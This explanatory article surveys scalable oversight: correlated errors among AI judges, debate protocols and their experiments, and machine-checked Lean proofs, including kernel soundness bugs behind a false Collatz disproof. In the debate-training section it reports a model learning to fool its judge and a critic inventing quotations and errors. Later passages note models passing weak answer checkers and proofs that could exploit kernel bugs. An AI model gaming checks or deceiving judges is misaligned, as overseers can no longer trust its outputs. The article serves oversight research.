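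Two models can both get a hard question wrong by choosing different options, so difficulty alone would not make them choose the same one. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options may be closer to the truth, and that more accurate models may tend to choose those.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same trend even if the models shared no real errors. Suppose 3% of four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and the models' real errors are independent and evenly spread over the options. Two models with real error rates of 40% would give matching answers on 36% of the questions that both appear to miss. With real error rates of 5%, they would match on 89%, because most of their apparent shared errors would be right answers that the key marks as wrong.

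Programming problems partly avoid this difficulty because a program has to run and pass tests, but the evidence from them is mixed. All the models Chen tested failed some of the same problems, but in Nogueira and colleagues' study of contest programs, stronger models overlapped less with other models. The claim that stronger models share more mistakes is therefore well supported for multiple-choice questions but uncertain elsewhere.

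Even where stronger models' errors are more correlated, the models can have fewer shared errors in total. If two models are each wrong 30% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both are wrong on 15.3% of questions. If two better models are each wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4%. But when one of the weaker models is wrong, the other is also wrong 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the stronger pair. So checking with a second model exposes a smaller share of the stronger model's mistakes.

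### Remedies with measured effects

Adding more models and combining their votes more cleverly have both helped little. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and estimating their reliability from patterns of agreement, but neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič let models see and respond to each other's estimates, which reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but left the shared part of the error almost unchanged.

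| Change | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges instead of five | Panel worth 2.18 votes instead of 1.96 | Kohli |
| Step-by-step reasoning by the judges | Correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 | Kohli |
| Five similarly accurate models instead of five copies of one | Error 6.6% lower | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| Three similarly accurate models instead of three attempts by the best | Accuracy 2.7 percentage points higher on one test | Chen |
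| Probes instead of written answers | False agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% | Gorbett and colleagues |

Mixing models helps most when they are about equally accurate. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models of unequal quality and found that, on hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič formed 4,928 mixtures from their 15 models, and none did significantly better than the best team of copies of a single model.

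The probes reduced false agreement because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on claims with known answers, which gave the probes an advantage. Using probes also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies seldom give customers who pay to use their models.

Probes can also help people decide which matching answers to review. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two models both accepted by how close either probe came to rejecting them. Among the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both models accepted. A reviewer who checked the claims closest to rejection would therefore find more than twice as many shared errors as one who checked the same number at random.

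## Debate: checking only the disputed step

When two models give different answers, finding out which is right can take as long as answering the question again. But if both answers come from long calculations that start from the same inputs, a referee can find the step where the calculations first differ and check only that step.

Debate between AI systems applies this idea to arguments in ordinary language. It can help a judge settle disputes about work too long to check in full. But the judge examines only what the two sides dispute, and so misses mistakes they share.

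### Where two calculations part

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client with a slow computer who pays several companies to run the same program. If the companies' results differ, the client can find out which is right without running the whole program.

Suppose two servers simulate a 360-month loan, adding interest and subtracting a payment each month, and report different final balances. The client acts as referee and asks both for the balance after month 180. These balances differ, so it asks about month 90, where they match. The servers therefore began to disagree between months 90 and 180, and each further question halves that range. If one server made its mistake in month 137, the referee learns after eight questions that the balances match after month 136 and differ after month 137. It then calculates that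 one month itself to see which server is wrong.

A calculation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds, because 2^30 is 1,073,741,824. A trillion steps would take 40.

For most programs, the servers would have to compare everything in memory, which may take up gigabytes. Each server therefore sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its memory at that step. Nobody has a practical way to find two different memory contents with the same hash, so a server cannot later claim that its memory held different values. At the disputed step, the servers reveal only the values that the step uses.

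The client gets the right result as long as one server is honest. A vote among ten servers fails if nine return the same wrong result, but in a debate the tenth can still win. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version for many servers in which each search eliminates at least one server.

"Honest" here means that the server ran the program correctly, so a server with a faulty chip doesn't count, even if the company running it means well. If every server returns the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. The referee also doesn't check the program itself, so it would miss a wrong interest rate in the code. This method can't settle a disagreement between two separately written programs, because their steps don't correspond.

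*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. The referee finds the disputed training step, then the disputed operation within it, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. But honest servers with different chips would disagree because of rounding, so they must all add numbers in the same fixed order. On one type of chip, the fixed order made a model with a billion parameters 58% slower at answering and 67% slower to train. Arun and colleagues also warn against choosing servers that might fail together, such as those run by companies that rent the same data center.

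### From calculations to arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information.
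4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems get better at winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems asked where to go on vacation. One answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali", which is warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler doesn't need to hear every argument for each place, because if both systems always choose their strongest point, this one line of argument is evidence about all the others. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

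Irving and colleagues also show how debate could check a count of prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the proposer gives a total of 26 because it counted 91, which is 7 × 13. The opponent disputes the total, so the proposer must split it into two smaller counts, and the opponent picks the one that is wrong.

| Proposer's two counts | Range the opponent disputes |
|---|---|
| 15 primes in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
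| 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 2 in 89–91, none in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 91 |

The judge adds up the counts at each stage and finally tests one number, 91. 1,000 splits would be enough for all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, although nobody could test all 2^1000 of them one at a time.

Their main theorem generalizes this example. Let H be a judge who works in polynomial time, the limit for checking a proof in the class NP. If a single system presents evidence x for its answer to a question q, the judge can check the problems in NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the judge can also decide claims of the form

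∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that the proposer has some statement x that convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Every further statement adds another layer. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in any board game with a limited number of moves.

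The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power. In the large version of the prime example, they would have to work out how many primes are below 2^1000, which takes around 2^500 steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs on the final point. But people often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and *AI safety via debate* lists this as one reason debate might fail.

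A first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small program, saw only six pixels of each image and recognized 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about their color, whereas a debater using words can make false claims.

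### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people about physics questions, Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can win by building a long argument in which a few steps are false but neither side knows which ones. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In Barnes and Christiano's simplest example, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit challenge number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A fast test shows that it does, so the honest debater knows the answer. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could factor the number by repeating the question with different values of X. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick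 to work, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard, but they found less obvious versions for every physics question they studied.

To build an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater looks for a claim that supports the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats this for many rounds. By the end, the argument probably contains several false claims that look like the ones an honest debater would make.

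The referee's search worked for the loan because each server had run the program and had its own balance for every month. In a debate, the dishonest side chooses the steps, and the honest side has never worked through them. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is false, ten random checks find it only 1% of the time, so the judge usually can't tell the argument from a correct one.

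### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making the proposer write everything out. In the basic version:

1. The proposer writes out its whole argument, in steps that a person could judge.
2. The opponent accepts the argument or points to one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, using the earlier steps it depends on.

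If the argument takes T steps, the honest side needs only about T·log T computing steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows.

People don't always agree on a judgment, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose the proposer, an AI system reviewing research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study because it estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

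This version works well only if small changes in the judgments have little effect on the final answer. The constants in the proof are also far from practical. Even if shifting every judgment by one percentage point changes the final probability by no more than one point, the protocol as written requires millions of judgments on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues meant to show how the required work grows, and a real system would presumably use far fewer judgments.

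The larger limitation is that a full argument may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short in the form an AI system uses can be impossibly long when broken into steps people can judge. For a large change to a program, the proposer would have to document why every piece of the code works.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to breaking down only the disputed parts, but change who has to find the flaw:

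1. The proposer, here called the prover, breaks its claim down into smaller claims.
2. The opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two continue with that claim in the same way until a person can judge the result.

If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of about 50%. The prover doesn't know where the factors are, so it can't show that either figure is wrong.

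An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover also wins, but only if it can find a stable way to break down its claim, so that small changes to the probabilities barely affect the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent claims all being true. An estimator that rates each claim 99.9% likely seems nearly right about each one, but the conclusion then gets a probability of only 37%. The protocol would reject such an argument even if it were correct.

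The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability badly. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

### Experiments with debate

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early results depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

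Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with nothing hidden. A stronger model solved a problem, a second copy of it criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The last column below shows how much better the weaker model judged under debate than under consultancy. The score counts right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

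| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

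Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. This is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models. A debater's advantage at solving problems did not predict the gain from debate. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique would have worked about as well with less computation.

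Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known technology topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

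The debate group's final score is only about eight points above guessing. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had about 92 and 80 people. Chance could easily produce a nine-point difference between groups that small. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, did better, at 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat consultancy, with human judges reaching 70.1%.

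Results with model judges were mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could have been due to chance.

These experiments used models that had not been trained on debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on contest mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions and earned a reward when the judge accepted them. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions and earned a reward when the judge rejected them.

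| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy stayed near its peak when the model trained with a critic. Without one, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of that model's solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. A team that has no right answers to compare with can't tell when to stop training, so this stability could matter more than the extra two points.

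The critic also had to keep its comments short. Without a word limit, it learned to win almost every time with long criticisms that swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less space to explain a subtle mistake.

### When both sides make the same mistake

If the opponent in the prime example also thinks that 91 is prime, both sides count 26 primes and the opponent disputes nothing. The judge never tests 91, so even a perfect judge would not catch the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a rule for using doubly-efficient debate after training, when no person is judging. Under this rule, the user trusts the proposer's output unless the opponent points out a flaw.

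Debate therefore only helps settle disagreements between two given systems and doesn't reduce false agreement between them. Reading the proposer's argument may help the opponent notice a mistake it would have made on its own. But even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes, and in the training experiment, one model played both sides.

Discussions in which models try to agree can make them share more errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three models answered questions and then discussed them. The discussion improved little on their first majority vote and consistently made all three more likely to give the same wrong answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions and attributed 65 to models reinforcing each other's false assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up but was not selected as the final answer.

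Unlike those models, debaters competing for a judge's approval have no reason to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) distinguishes these two arrangements and finds that both can fail. Competition discourages debaters from going along with claims they have identified as false, but it can't make them recognize false claims they have judged to be true.

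### Rewarding objections and assigning sides

One remedy is to pay for objections. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) considers two companies that agree to return the same false result, and proposes a large reward for whichever one breaks the agreement and tells the truth. This works against collusion because each company knows the result is false. It doesn't help with honest mistakes, because a company that doesn't know its result is wrong doesn't know there is a reward to claim.

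A reward can still make an opponent search harder for flaws, and Kenton and colleagues' critic did learn to find skipped steps and unjustified claims. It also learned to object to correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. If a critic objects to nearly everything, its objections give the judge little information, and the result depends on the judge's own ability. Barnes and Christiano's rules discourage empty objections by deducting a small part of a debater's score for pursuing an objection.

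Another remedy is to assign debaters opposite sides, so that there is always a dispute. Carro and colleagues did this because truthful debaters might otherwise have taken the same position. But the researchers already knew the truth and had written one true and one false statement for each debate. Outside an experiment, the right answer may not be among the options. Even if it is, the debater assigned to it may believe it is false and argue badly.

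If one side is assigned to attack whatever the proposer says, the debate doesn't need a second answer, but the attacker still has to find the mistake. An opponent that believes all the counts of primes, but has to dispute one at each split, can only guess. Its chance of choosing the right half six times in a row, and so reaching 91, is 1 in 64. In a calculation with a billion steps, one of them wrong, the chance would be about one in a billion.

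## Machine-checked proofs that no person has read

In a debate over a long argument, someone has to find the wrong step, which may be one of a billion. A formal proof avoids this problem because its author writes it in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. The author may be an AI system, and the proof may be far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, such a proof settled the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain the whole argument.

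When several independent checkers accept a formal proof, the stated theorem almost certainly follows from the axioms, even if nobody understands why. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. A proof designed to exploit bugs in the checkers can also get past more than one of them.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software called a proof assistant. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

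In Lean, a proof is an expression built from earlier results, and a small program, the kernel, works out what each expression proves. Suppose the library contains the theorem that every whole number divisible by 4 is even. Someone has a proof h that 4 divides 12 and wants to prove that 12 is even. The formal proof applies the theorem to the number 12 and the proof h, and the kernel checks it as follows:

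1. It looks up the theorem, which reads "for every n, if 4 divides n, then n is even".
2. It replaces n with 12, which gives "if 4 divides 12, then 12 is even".
3. It compares the condition, "4 divides 12", with what h proves.
4. Because they match, it concludes that the expression proves "12 is even" and compares this with the claim.

If h proved that 4 divides 16 instead, the kernel would reject the proof at step 3. These checks don't require understanding why the theorem is true or why the author used it. A proof of 17 million lines has far more steps, but the kernel still checks each one against results it has already accepted, so a formal proof of any length is a certificate.

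The chain of earlier results starts from Lean's fixed logical rules and three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof choose an element from any collection that isn't empty. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes any extra assumption in the proof and any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap. For mathematicians used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that showed how to translate set theory into a logic like Lean's and, with some extra axioms, back again.

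Most of Lean's code helps people and AI systems write proofs, and mistakes there do no harm as long as the kernel is right. Lean can export a finished proof as plain data for other kernels to check. Chris Bailey wrote one such kernel, nanoda, in the programming language Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself.

Formal proofs used to be fairly short because people had to write them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns sphere packing, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

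### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about such code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
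4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

A mistake like this, which makes the formal statement false, usually comes to light because nobody can prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the code stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, the kernel would accept a valid proof using an argument that Fermat found, and the result would still carry the theorem's name.

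Buzzard found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

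Some formal statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, but the meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad and let in extra groups could go unnoticed.

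Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

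Code that compiles may still prove something other than what its title suggests, because a definition elsewhere can change what a name means. The program Comparator tests for this. Someone trustworthy writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement but no proof. According to the description on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution in sandboxes. It then checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and has the kernel replay the proof. A stricter setting uses several kernels to reduce the chance that a bug in one decides the result.

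### Checking the Riemann hypothesis in a day

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Thousands of published results assume he was right. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge released 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no paper. Alpöge chose not to publish a version in ordinary language, which had run past 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

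Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the files the same day. The table shows the main results from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all from November 20.

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted all | About 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the whole exported proof | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
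| con-leche, on the whole exported proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorems with the challenge file | All five matched | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all | About 21:55 |

The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and the fastest kernel checked it in minutes. Finding the proof had taken weeks, judging by Alpöge's timeline for the project, which covers nearly six weeks.

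The five theorems are two equivalent forms of the Riemann hypothesis and three versions of a similar statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. All five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files the proof uses were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered the library's definitions.

A few programs did not reach a verdict at first, for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Lean4lean reached its limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related kernel, con-ron, could not process one type of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded these results as "declined" to distinguish them from rejections.

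On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and con-leche's own comparison mode had both confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. The kernels had worked from the exported data, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

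Maier reports that on the morning of November 22, neither the standard version of Lean's official kernel nor a hardened "paranoid" version had finished checking the full exported proof, although the joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked it. The kernel stages of the main Comparator run were also incomplete, according to Maier. These kernels use only one thread and need many hours for a proof of this size. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), which covers checks up to November 26, gives no result for these runs. Since the official kernel had already accepted every file separately, these runs would mainly have confirmed that the exported copy was sound.

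A shorter proof soon made the unfinished runs less important. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version they had rewritten with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's full Comparator run on this edition finished the next day, after five hours. All six kernels accepted the proof, and the five theorems matched the challenge file. His cluster did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on.

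### The lines that a person has to read

A kernel can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that this statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements, which take up about twenty lines of code. In Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, any complex number s at which Riemann's function ζ equals zero has a real part of 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or 1.

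The exception for negative even numbers is needed because ζ is zero at all of them, so without it s = −2 would be a counterexample.

In ordinary mathematics, ζ has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it about −0.977. An early version of the formal statement did not make an exception for s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis. Because the value isn't 0, the two versions are equivalent.

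Two of the statements about L-functions cover only numbers whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some L-functions have zeros with real part 0, so writing ≤ instead of < would make the statements false.

Identical lines can have different meanings if the definitions they rely on differ. The original proof and Sernau's version use different releases of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions are the same in both releases but some lower-level ones differ, and he did not formally check that the two sets of definitions are equivalent. Strictly speaking, the complete Comparator run therefore applies only to the hypothesis as the newer release defines it.

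People can also overstate what a formal proof shows. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar review of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

A formal proof also provides little support for a written proof that argues differently. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with a written proof and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the two proofs do not correspond. An AI system translating a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts its code, so it may replace a faulty step with a different argument that works. The formal theorem would then be true, but the written proof could still be wrong.

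Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program stops, a problem no computer can solve in general. No program could therefore certify every translation, though experts can still check a particular short statement. The Riemann proof avoided the problem of a mismatched paper because there was no written proof to match, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

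### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

Four months before the Riemann proof, both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted a false theorem about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applied repeatedly to 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

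On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a version of nanoda about a week old. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel lacked a check on one kind of definition, and nanoda had that check but lacked a different one.

The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, because its developers had just fixed their mistake. Lean4lean had the same mistake as Lean's kernel, because its author had copied the design of that part from the official code. The backup unit on the Ariane 5 rocket failed for the same basic reason.

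Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the bug worked even against Comparator and urged users to update nanoda as well. The developers then added the case to a public set of tests, included nanoda by default in the online version of Comparator, and began tracking its updates daily.

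They also looked for more soundness bugs, the kind that let a kernel accept a false theorem. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI helped by using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel in August, five of which fixed soundness bugs. Two of those bugs, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, could have let a false proof through Comparator if no other kernel was in use. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three more soundness problems, which developers found through adversarial testing with AI.

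The incident also renewed a dispute about whether extra kernels are worth having. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He prefers systems such as HOL Light, which assume very little and derive everything else, so that the kernel has fewer places for bugs.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes Selsam found. This shows that a second kernel can block a false proof, though it doesn't fully answer Paulson. Selsam found these mistakes by searching for them, not because nanoda and Lean's kernel had given different results on a proof.

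### Accidents and deliberate searches

Using several kernels protects better against accidents than against a search for weaknesses. If two kernels have unrelated bugs that each affect one ordinary proof in a million, both would fail on the same proof by chance only once in a trillion proofs.

Kernel bugs that ordinary proofs rarely trigger may still be found by someone searching for them. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a person with a strong AI model has a 30% chance of finding a usable bug in any one kernel. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding one in each of two kernels is 9%, and a single false proof may then be able to exploit both bugs, as the Collatz disproof did. With five kernels, the chance falls to about 0.24%, or one in 400. Extra kernels therefore still help against a deliberate search, but far less than the rate of accidental failures would suggest.

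The kernels are also less independent than their number suggests. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection. At least one, *sonanoda*, is a modified copy of nanoda, so a bug in nanoda could let a false proof past both.

Nobody has shown that AI systems exploit kernels on their own initiative. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Kumar believed it was a coincidence that the nanoda mistake became known just before his disproof, but he could not rule out that his model had seen the report.

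Breitner's remark reflects one expert's experience and may not hold for later models. Models in training have already learned to get past weaker checks, such as the answer matcher that accepted strings of nonsense. A developer who rewards a model whenever a kernel accepts its proof would also reward proofs that exploit a bug in the kernel.

### Kernels that come with their own proof

Adding kernels makes a joint failure less likely, but a proof that a kernel is correct can rule out a whole class of bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) presents con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner.

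The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a system of sets in which all the accepted statements are true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one. The guarantee covers Lean's logic as well as the program, so it also addresses the worry that the logic might contain a contradiction.

This guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

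- The set theory used in the proof must be consistent.
- Lean's official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof, must have been right to accept it.
- The formal statement of con-leche's consistency must say what its authors intended.
- The compiler must have turned con-leche into correct machine code, and the supporting software, such as the routines for very large numbers, must work properly.

To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so checking a proof with both programs gives strong protection against compiler errors. But using both gives little protection against a mistake in the consistency proof, because con-ron's guarantee depends on that proof too.

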